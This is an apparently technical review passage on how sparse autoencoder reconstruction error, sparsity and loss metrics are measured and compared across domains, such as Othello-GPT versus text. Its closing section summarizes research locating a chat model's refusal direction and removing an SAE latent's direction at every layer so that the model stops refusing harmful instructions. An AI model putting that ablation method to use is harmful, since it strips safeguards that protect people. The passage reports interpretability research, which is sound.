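Lieberum and colleagues leave out start, end and padding tokens in both training and evaluation. This is sensible but doesn't always remove the outliers. In Delisle and Tan's study, dropping the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. It is therefore necessary to check for outliers after removing the special tokens.

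Position also matters among ordinary tokens. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the reconstruction error at each position for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error rose rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on the site:

- On the outputs of the attention layer, which moves information between tokens, the error kept rising but was essentially flat after 100 tokens.
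- On MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- On the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

They suggest that attention does more once there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process short local patterns. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and guess that the residual stream holds more features by then.

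An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so all its tokens fall in the range of positions where the error on text is still rising at two of the three sites. If Othello-GPT behaves the same way, comparing its games with long documents would make its error look too low. This effect can't explain the MIT students' result, because they found a higher error on Othello. It would also be small on MLP outputs, the site used for the Pythia dictionaries.

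Engels and colleagues avoid the problem on text by discarding the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage. A 60-move Othello game is too short for this. The alternative is to report both models' errors at each position and compare them over the same range, such as tokens 10 to 59. This equalizes the amount of context but not what it represents, because later tokens in an Othello game also correspond to fuller boards.

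### Why the same L1 coefficient enforces different sparsity

FVU corrects the measurement for scale, but scale also affects training. Take an SAE trained with the squared error and an L1 penalty, and make every activation $c$ times as long. The dictionary's directions have a fixed length of 1, so the latents must become $c$ times as large to reproduce the longer activations. The training loss is then

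$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,c\sum_i z_i \;=\; c^2\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i z_i\Big).$$

The factor $c^2$ doesn't affect which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on the longer activations with a coefficient of $\lambda$ is the same as training on the original ones with $\lambda/c$. If one model's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same coefficient is a tenth as strong for the model with longer activations.

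A single latent illustrates the effect. Suppose its direction is perpendicular to those of the other active latents, and let $a$ be the activation's component along it. The latent's value $z$ adds $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss. This term is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the threshold is 0.2, so a component of 0.15 is too small to activate the latent. If every activation doubles in length, the component becomes 0.3 and the latent switches on, so L0 rises although the activations have the same structure.

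With an unsquared error, as in the later Pythia-70M dictionaries of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the loss becomes

$$c\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda\,c\sum_i z_i \;=\; c\,\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\Big),$$

and the coefficient keeps its strength. A penalty on L0 itself, as in JumpReLU, doesn't grow with the activations at all, so against a squared error its effective strength falls to $\lambda/c^2$.

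*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post, makes a similar argument about the L1 penalty and shows that activation lengths differ across the layers of GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma. The simplest solution is to rescale the activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues scale the activations at each site to an average squared length of 1, then undo the scaling after training. This makes the same coefficient work more reliably across layers.

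Rescaling doesn't guarantee equal sparsity, because the number of latents that pass the threshold depends on how the variance is distributed. A domain with a few strong features per token will have a lower L0 than one with many weak features, even at the same total variance and $\lambda$.

### Comparing curves of error against sparsity

A comparison should measure L0, since it can't be matched through the coefficient. One commenter on *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* objected that the post hadn't compared its two designs at equal L0, and said a factor of 2 in L0 makes "a pretty huge difference" to reconstruction. The commenter recommended comparing whole curves, or two SAEs with almost exactly the same L0.

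To draw such a curve, one fixes the dictionary size, trains several SAEs with different penalties, and plots FVU against L0. Curves can separate explanations that look the same at a single point. The following FVUs are invented:

| L0 | Language model | Game model that needs a denser code | Game model with structure the dictionary can't capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
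| 40 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

At an L0 of 20, the two game models have nearly the same reconstruction error, and both do worse than the language model. But one of them just needs a denser code, and it matches each of the language model's errors from 0.20 down to 0.09 with exactly twice as many active latents. The other model's error levels off near 0.24, and allowing more active latents hardly reduces it.

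If the MIT students are right that sparsity worsens reconstruction more on reasoning tasks, the results should look something like the denser-code column. Othello should need more active latents at any given FVU, and its error should rise more steeply as L0 falls. If Othello's curve levelled off at a high value instead, sparsity would not be the main problem. If the two curves coincided, the difference in the students' MSEs would have come from scale or unequal L0.

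Training a separate SAE for every point takes a lot of compute, and an ordinary TopK SAE trained at one value of $k$ can't simply be reused at others. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of active latents after training, the error kept falling until slightly above the training value of $k$, then rose substantially. Balagansky and colleagues change the training loss to avoid this problem. They rank a token's active latents by value, reconstruct the activation from the top one, the top two and so on up to 128, and minimise the average error. On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, a single SAE trained this way matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 latents. Calculating the error for only every eighth reconstruction worked equally well. With this method, comparing two domains would need one training run for each domain and dictionary size.

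### Whether equal L0 is fair

Even with full curves, it isn't obvious that two domains should be compared at equal L0. The argument for doing so is that both SAEs then use the same number of latents per token. If two dictionaries of the same size each use 40 latents per token and one leaves more of the variance unexplained, sparse coding works less well in that dictionary's domain.

An equal L0 may not suit both domains, because they may differ in how many features are active at once. An L0 of 40 is more than enough if a typical token has 20 active features, but not if it has 80. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* says it is unclear how many features to expect per token, but that it makes sense for larger models and later layers to have more. The number probably varies within a domain too, which is why Gao and colleagues consider TopK's fixed number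 per token likely suboptimal. An L0 that is too low or too high can also distort what the latents represent, so the same L0 might work well for one domain and distort the latents in the other.

Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up two questions. The first is whether reasoning needs denser codes. A larger number of active features in Othello is the answer to that question, so there is no reason to correct for it. The second is whether SAEs find the features of one domain less reliably, and testing that requires giving each domain the L0 that suits it. Nobody knows that value for a real model, so reconstruction curves are much more useful for the first question than for the second.

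Some activations are also easier to compress than others, whatever the method. Comparing an SAE with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, helps account for this. If an SAE on one domain has a low FVU and PCA does almost as well, the activations probably occupy few dimensions, and the low FVU is weak evidence of sparse features. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed the variance outside the dominant direction better than two PCA baselines with 64 components, but the SAEs still left 12% to 33% of it unexplained.

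### Description length

L0 treats a latent from a dictionary of 500 as equal to one from a dictionary of 16 million. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that takes the size of the dictionary into account. They imagine sending each activation to a friend who already has the decoder. For every active latent, one must send its value, which takes $B$ bits, and its place in a dictionary of $D$ latents, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits. The description length per token is then at most about

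$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the sparsest extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and use a single latent each time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, though the SAE has the advantage of being allowed some error (it explains 93% of the variance), while the other two methods are exact.

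To use the measure, one chooses an error tolerance, trains several SAEs that meet it, rounds their latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and calculates each SAE's description length in bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this for SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had learned a dictionary of pen strokes. Denser SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and sparser ones learned something close to whole digits from the dataset.

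Description length and L0 can rank SAEs differently. Suppose that, at the same FVU, one SAE uses 32 of 8,192 latents and another uses 30 of 32,768. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value, plus 13 bits for its index in the first SAE or 15 in the second. The first SAE therefore needs 640 bits and the second 660, although the second has the lower L0.

Splitting features produces the same kind of conflict. Suppose two independent features each appear on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can give each feature its own latent, or it can use three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The second option lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the code length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token if each latent is coded as efficiently as its frequency allows. If the two features usually appear together, the extra latent can reduce the total code length.

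To compare two domains, one would set the same FVU as the tolerance for both and compare the bits. This allows a fair trade between dictionary size and L0, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about equal budgets, because a model that has to keep track of more will need more bits however well the SAE works. The measure also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which are negligible for a large dataset but not for a small one, and it requires training a whole set of SAEs for each domain.

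### Dictionary width and training tokens

At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so it reaches a lower error more easily. Gao and colleagues therefore say that comparing MSE across different numbers of latents is "not a fair comparison". They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so comparing models of different sizes at equal width isn't automatically fair.

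They measured how the normalised error of SAEs trained on GPT-4 depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active, $k$, and fitted the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active because the product $\ln k\,\ln n$ has a negative coefficient. The second term doesn't depend on $n$.

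With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.30 for one of 16.8 million. The constant term contributes 0.20 to each. Making the dictionary 128 times as large therefore removes a bit more than half of the error above that constant.

Wider dictionaries also need more training. The number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew with dictionary width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues likewise trained their smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and their largest on 16 billion. If researchers train dictionaries of different widths on the same number of tokens, the wider ones may be further from the lowest error they could reach.

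Two SAEs of equal width trained on the same number of tokens may not be equally close to convergence. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs took noticeably longer to converge on earlier layers of GPT-2 small than on later ones, and SAEs trained on two different models could easily differ as much. It is safer to train each SAE until its error levels off and to report the number of tokens and the share of latents still in use.

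### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the formula to need a constant term, because a large enough dictionary can in principle reproduce any activation. But including one made the formula fit much better. They suspect that activations contain components with little or no structure, which a sparse dictionary can hardly learn. To test this, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. Using ten times as many latents reduced the error by about 9% on the noise, compared with about 45% on GPT-2 small's activations.

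Engels and colleagues studied this remaining error, which researchers call "dark matter", in existing SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used linear regression to predict the SAEs' error vectors from the original activations. The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and less for wider dictionaries. Predicting only the squared length of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The SAEs were thus systematically missing some directions. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

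The part that regression couldn't predict, the nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided L0 was fixed. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU as $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the number of latents, and put the nonlinear part at 0.122. This gives the following breakdown:

| Latents | Total FVU | Part that shrinks with width | Linear part that remains | Nonlinear part |
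|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

The nonlinear part of the error seems to differ in kind from the rest. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. A weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

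Shi and colleagues point out that these constants are extrapolated beyond the widths anyone has measured and are not proven minimums for every method. They also warn that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part was roughly constant only in the middle layers. In the other layers they examined, it appeared to shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew.

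The breakdown can still help explain why one domain has a higher error than another. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies it to SAEs trained only on clinical text and to the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, all on Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and more of it was nonlinear. The general SAEs left more linear structure, which a dictionary could in principle have learned. For Othello, if a large part of the error shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, that would suggest the students' dictionaries were too small. Their hypothesis would be better supported by a larger nonlinear part than on text, at equal L0 and after enough training, than by a higher MSE.

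## Effects of reconstruction error on the model's predictions

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of an activation is missing from the reconstruction, but not how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. Squared error weights errors of the same size equally in every direction of activation space. The layers that read the activation respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so two reconstructions with equal error can worsen the model's predictions by very different amounts.

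*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on Pythia models, explains this with a standard approximation. If the reconstruction differs from the activation $x$ by a small error $\delta$, the next-token loss changes by about

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx g\cdot\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises along each coordinate. Suppose $g = (2,\ 0.1)$. An error of 0.3 along the first coordinate raises the loss by about 0.6, and the same error along the second raises it by about 0.03. The squared error is 0.09 both times. An error of −0.3 along the first coordinate has that squared error too, yet it lowers the loss by about 0.6.

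Training on squared error favours the directions with the most variance, because fitting them removes the most error. These directions don't necessarily have large gradients.

### Delta loss and loss recovered

To measure the damage directly, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical protocol, which uses 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens from The Pile. The model processes the same text three times:

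1. unmodified, which gives the loss $L_{\text{clean}}$
2. with the SAE's reconstruction in place of every activation at one layer, which gives $L_{\text{splice}}$
3. with a vector of zeros in place of every activation at that layer, which gives $L_{\text{zero}}$

Delta loss is $L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{clean}}$. Delisle and Tan call the same quantity "splice cost". A delta loss of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 26% in the geometric mean, since $e^{-0.3}$ is 0.74. Loss recovered compares this rise with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

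$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{delta loss}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A loss-recovered score of 1 means that replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions left the loss unchanged, and 0 means the reconstructions were no better than zeros. High scores are easy to reach because zeroing the residual stream destroys almost all of a model's ability to predict text. Gao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the training compute needed to reach the same loss. With reconstructions from one of their SAEs, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

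### Why loss recovered doesn't compare across domains

Suppose that splicing raises the loss by 0.3 in each of two domains. In the first, deleting the activations raises the loss from 3 to 10, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/7, or 95.7%. In the second, deletion raises it from 2 to 5, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/3, or 90%. The SAE in the first domain looks better only because deletion raises the loss more there. Conversely, a score of 90% in both domains would suggest equal performance, even though splicing would raise the loss by 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

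Papers also attach similar names to different formulas. Take the first domain again, and suppose its loss is 8 when the mean activation replaces every activation. The same SAE then gets four different scores:

- *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) measure against zeros, which gives 95.7%.
- *SharedSAE* (2026) measures against the dataset's mean activation, which gives 94%.
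- *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses $2 - L_{\text{splice}}/L_{\text{clean}}$, which gives 90%. It warns readers not to compare its figures with other papers' without converting them.
- Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use "recovered" cross-entropy for the spliced loss itself, which is 3.3. Here lower is better.

Publishing the individual losses avoids the problem, since anyone can then compute whichever ratio they prefer.

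A further difficulty is that the moves in Othello-GPT's synthetic games are random, so even a perfect predictor can't predict which legal move comes next. With ten legal moves, its best prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. This irreducible loss varies by position and is zero when only one move is legal. Text also has an irreducible loss, but its value is unknown.

Loss recovered also depends on vocabulary size. If deletion leaves each model predicting all its tokens with equal probability, the loss is 4.09 for Othello-GPT's 60 tokens, only 1.79 above the minimum in a position with ten legal moves. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens it is 10.82, about 7.5 above an ordinary loss of 3.3 on text. The same delta loss of 0.3 then gives a loss recovered of 83% on Othello and 96% on text.

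Delta loss avoids the varying denominator, but the same rise can still reflect different errors. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, a rise of 0.3 could mean that 26% of the probability has moved to illegal ones, a serious failure for a model whose top prediction is almost never illegal. It could also mean that the model now favours some legal moves over others, which is a much smaller fault. Text has no comparable distinction between legal and illegal continuations.

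### Reconstruction errors and random errors

If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, an SAE's error would harm its predictions about as much as random noise of the same length. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small, using Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from the original as the SAE's reconstruction. Gurnee then substituted the reconstruction and the random point separately, and compared the next-token predictions in each case with the unmodified model's.

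The main metric was KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Depending on the layer, the SAE's reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. They also raised the loss two to four times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio of KL divergences was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations:

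- The L1 penalty's shrinkage might have been to blame. But shortening the original activations to the length of their reconstructions hardly changed the predictions, and restoring the reconstructions to full length made the KL divergence slightly worse.
- Splicing at every token might let related errors build up along the sequence. But when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage to the prediction at that token.

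Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions were about as harmful to the model's predictions as the average random point, and many were far worse. Tokens that were hard at one layer tended to be hard at others, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

One possible explanation Gurnee listed is that random noise is an unfairly mild comparison. If real activations occupied only half the dimensions and the model ignored the rest, about half of the noise's squared length would fall in the ignored dimensions, while an SAE trained on real activations would make most of its errors in the dimensions the model uses.

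Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation. They reproduced Gurnee's result with ordinary random noise, then replaced the noise with more realistic errors. For the direction of each error, they used either the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or the difference between two real activations. With either method, the damage to the model's predictions was much closer to the damage from SAE errors of the same length, and at layer 6 it nearly matched for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values. Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the match varied considerably between layers and they couldn't explain why.

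A reader of Gurnee's post suggested another mechanism. A model that stores many overlapping features has to ignore weak readings as interference. Random noise adds only a little to each reading, so the model filters it out, whereas an SAE's error is concentrated in a few features and is not filtered out. One objection, raised in a reply, is that every reconstruction should then be far more harmful than random noise, but many in Gurnee's test were not.

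Lee and Heimersheim's result makes it unlikely that SAE errors are unusually destructive. It also confirms that the length of an error does not reliably predict its effect, since two kinds of noise of equal length had very different effects. They found further evidence in "end-to-end" SAEs, which other researchers had trained to preserve the model's output distribution. These SAEs generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors, the predictions changed little until the vectors were about 50 units long. The average distance between two real activations is 82.

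### Disagreements between FVU and delta loss

The effect of reconstruction error on the model's predictions depends on where in the model the SAE sits. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVUs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2, but consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers pass on. A single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is small relative to the whole stream. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall et al., 2025) reports the same pattern for Gemma 3. Comparing Othello with text by delta loss therefore requires SAEs at matching sites.

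An SAE on a larger model can also explain more of the variance yet raise the loss by a larger percentage. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares TopK SAEs with 8 active latents on the middle layers of two Pythia models. On the 70-million-parameter model, the SAE explained 80.7% of the variance, and splicing in its reconstructions raised the loss by 66%. On the 410-million-parameter model, the SAE explained 96.1%, but the loss rose by 76.5%. The margins of error for the two increases overlap, though the larger model had higher variance explained and a larger relative increase in loss at all six sparsity levels tested.

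The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, nearly all of it in one direction, which would inflate the variance explained. Undertraining was also partly responsible, since each SAE had seen only 10 million tokens. After training on 100 million tokens with 32 active latents, the rises in loss fell to 10.2% for the smaller model and 8.0% for the larger, reversing their order. The log has no equally long runs on both models with 8 active latents, where the original disagreement was largest.

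*ReSAE* reports a similar disagreement within a single model, Pythia-1.4B. Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers at once with reconstructions. They compared ordinary SAEs with a design that predicts each layer's activation from the previous chosen layer and uses an SAE only for the remainder. The new design explained less of the variance at every sparsity level (78.0% to 86.4%, against 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs), but it preserved the model's predictions better when every SAE received activations from the unmodified model. With 320 active latents, its loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

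The new design's advantage was less consistent when each SAE received activations that earlier splices had altered. Ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, while the new design did better with 160 and 320. Delta loss over several layers therefore also depends on whether errors pass from one SAE to the next.

### Mathematics, parliamentary debates and chat

Gemma Scope includes an early comparison of mathematical and ordinary text, in which Lieberum and colleagues measured the delta loss of their SAEs on several subsets of The Pile. Delta loss was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of automatically generated problems with short answers, and highest on Europarl, which consists of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suggest that it was low on the mathematics because the text is so formulaic, and high on Europarl because the SAEs were trained on mostly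 English text.

The mathematics subset had the lowest delta loss, which would be unexpected if SAEs simply did worse on reasoning. This result is stronger than the Othello comparison in one respect, because the same model and SAEs processed all the subsets. It is still weak evidence about reasoning, since much of the text in such a collection is the stock wording of the questions, and the solutions aren't written out. A model may also predict formulaic text so confidently that a sizeable activation error hardly affects the loss. The SAEs could therefore have a low delta loss without capturing whatever the model uses to work out the answers.

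Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on one model work on a version of it tuned for conversation. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with two sets of SAEs. One set had been trained on the base model, and the other on the chat model's activations as it processed ordinary documents in a chat format. The base model's SAEs were almost as good as the chat model's by delta loss, but compared less well by FVU.

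Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that chat tuning mostly changes the strength of features the base model already has. It may also add some chat-specific features that have little influence on the next token. An SAE that misses these features would have a higher FVU but almost the same delta loss. If the conjecture is right, delta loss is the wrong measure for studying what chat tuning added. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues released a version of every SAE fine-tuned for the chat model.

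### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Delta loss can also be negative. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used gradients to find the layer that most influenced the prediction, and reconstructed only that layer's activation. With 64 active latents, splicing in the reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, which gave a loss recovered of 1.03. An ordinary TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10.

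Choosing the layer requires a target token. The main experiments used the true next token, which might have leaked the answer. Zeng and colleagues checked this by using the model's own top prediction instead, and the loss still fell by 0.21.

By the other measures, this SAE was a worse copy than the ordinary one. Its normalised squared error was 0.24, against 0.13, and its KL divergence from the original predictions was 495 on the paper's scale, against 109. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder to bring the predictions closer to the original model's. This reduced the KL divergence to 98 but worsened the delta loss from −0.20 to +0.07.

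They attribute this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. They split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back separately. Restoring the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33, while restoring the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11. Under the linear approximation $g\cdot\delta$, adding a perpendicular vector would not change the loss, so the approximation does not hold for errors this large. The choice of model may also have helped, since chat tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text and leave more room for improvement.

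Zeng and colleagues regard the higher KL divergence as a by-product of sharper predictions. But a model that predicts better with the SAE in place behaves differently from the original model, which the SAE is supposed to help explain. Delta loss measures how well the altered model predicts the text, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly, and the SAE with the lowest delta loss can be less faithful than another.

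A delta loss of zero can be misleading too, because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Suppose a model chooses between two possible tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at another. If splicing swaps these probabilities, the average loss stays the same and loss recovered is 100%, but the more likely token has changed at both positions and the average KL divergence is 0.83.

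Gurnee preferred KL divergence to loss recovered because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so the probabilities of the other tokens can change without affecting it. A reader replied that some of those changes may be noise that an SAE need not reproduce, but agreed that they could matter if the model were confidently wrong and the SAE changed which wrong tokens it favored.

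Delta loss and KL divergence should nearly agree on Othello. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, its predictions already match the random process that generated the games, so no change can lower its average loss, and the expected delta loss equals the KL divergence. Models of text are imperfect predictors, so splicing in a reconstruction can improve some of their predictions while damaging others. When delta loss is compared between Othello and text, the Othello value therefore measures faithfulness, while the text value is also lowered by accidental improvements.

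## Comparing dictionaries trained on different data

An SAE reconstructs activations best when they come from the kind of data it learned from. A gap in error between two domains can therefore come from the SAE's training and not from the domains themselves. Studies that compare domains follow one of three designs:

| Design | What differs between the two errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, one model, two datasets | The test data | Gemma Scope's SAEs on mathematics and on parliamentary debates |
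| Two dictionaries, one model | The training data, and also the test data if each dictionary is scored on its own | An SAE trained on chat and an SAE trained on web text |
| Two dictionaries, two models | The model, the data and the dictionary | Othello-GPT and Pythia-70M |

If a dictionary has a higher reconstruction error on one dataset than on another, it fits the first dataset less well. That dataset may be harder to code sparsely, or it may have been rare in the dictionary's training data. The two errors are not enough to tell which.

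Researchers can separate these explanations by training two dictionaries on the same model with different datasets, then testing each dictionary on the other's dataset. This is possible because either dictionary can process any activation the model produces. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* trains two such dictionaries, one on written reasoning and the other on direct answers.

In the Othello comparison, the model, the data and the dictionary all change together, so the higher error could come from any of them. Swapping dictionaries between the two models would not isolate the cause, because the coordinates of their activation spaces are unrelated. A Pythia dictionary would run on Othello activations, since both have 512 dimensions, but the resulting error would be meaningless. A single model trained on both Othello games and text would make swapping meaningful, though it might not represent Othello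 the way a specialised model does.

### The cross-evaluation grid

Scoring every dictionary on every dataset gives a grid of reconstruction losses. Comparing two dictionaries on the same dataset shows the effect of their training data. Comparing the losses of dictionaries that were each scored on the kind of data they were trained on shows whether one domain is harder to reconstruct even with matching training data.

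Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, filled in such a grid for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and another on The Pile. Both SAEs have 32,768 latents and were trained at the middle layer on 400 million tokens, with identical settings. The researchers formatted each Pile passage as a user's message so that the two datasets had the same layout.

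| SAE trained on | Scored on | L0 | FVU | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.188 | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.246 | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.192 | 0.280 | 97.1% |

The two SAEs have almost the same FVU when each is scored on the kind of data it was trained on (0.188 and 0.192), so neither dataset is noticeably harder. The Pile SAE's FVU is 28% higher on chat than on The Pile, and the chat SAE's is 37% higher on The Pile than on chat. A researcher with only one of these SAEs would have wrongly concluded that the dataset that SAE was not trained on was harder.

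A mismatch between training and test data raises the FVU by an average of 0.062 over the grid, while the choice of test data changes it by only 0.008. The mismatched SAEs also use more latents per token than the matched ones on the same dataset, so this increase would probably be larger at equal L0.

On matched data, the FVUs are nearly equal, but delta loss is 0.390 for chat and 0.280 for The Pile. Kissane and colleagues also trained two SAEs on the base model, before chat tuning. Their matched FVUs are again close (0.199 for chat and 0.207 for The Pile), but delta loss is now lower on chat (0.159 against 0.274). Chat tuning therefore reversed which dataset has the larger loss increase from splicing, and the FVUs do not reflect this change.

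Each cell of the grid comes from a single SAE, scored on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens. The difference of 0.004 between the matched FVUs could easily be noise. The increase in FVU from a mismatch is about 15 times as large and appears on both datasets.

### The refusal direction

The Pile SAE was much worse than the chat SAE for one specific purpose, even though it recovers only about one percentage point less of the loss on chat data.

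Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a single direction in activation space. To find the direction, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations at the last token for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They then did the same with the SAE's reconstructions. If $r$ is the true direction and $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error (activation minus reconstruction) for each kind of instruction, the reconstructed direction is

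$$\hat r = r - (\bar e_{\text{harmful}} - \bar e_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Errors that are the same on average for harmful and harmless instructions cancel, however large they are, but an error that depends on harmfulness remains and can be too small to change the FVU much. Suppose the activations at this position have a variance of 100 and $r$ has a length of 2, so that harmful and harmless instructions each lie 1 unit from their midpoint. If an SAE misses this direction completely, its reconstructed refusal direction is zero, but this adds only 1 to the squared error, which raises the FVU by 0.01 at that position and by almost nothing when averaged over all tokens.

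Kissane and colleagues found that the chat SAE's reconstruction was much closer to the true direction than the Pile SAE's, both in angle and in relative squared error. The difference was even clearer when they rebuilt the direction from only a few latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

They also examined the three latents in each SAE whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. Two of the chat SAE's latents responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third responded at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE also had a latent for the end of harmless instructions. Of its other two, one responded to the special tokens that separate messages, often after the assistant's answer, and the other responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

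As a causal test, Kissane and colleagues picked the latent in each SAE that was most similar to the refusal direction and removed that latent's direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. They then gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but left tests of its other abilities to future work.

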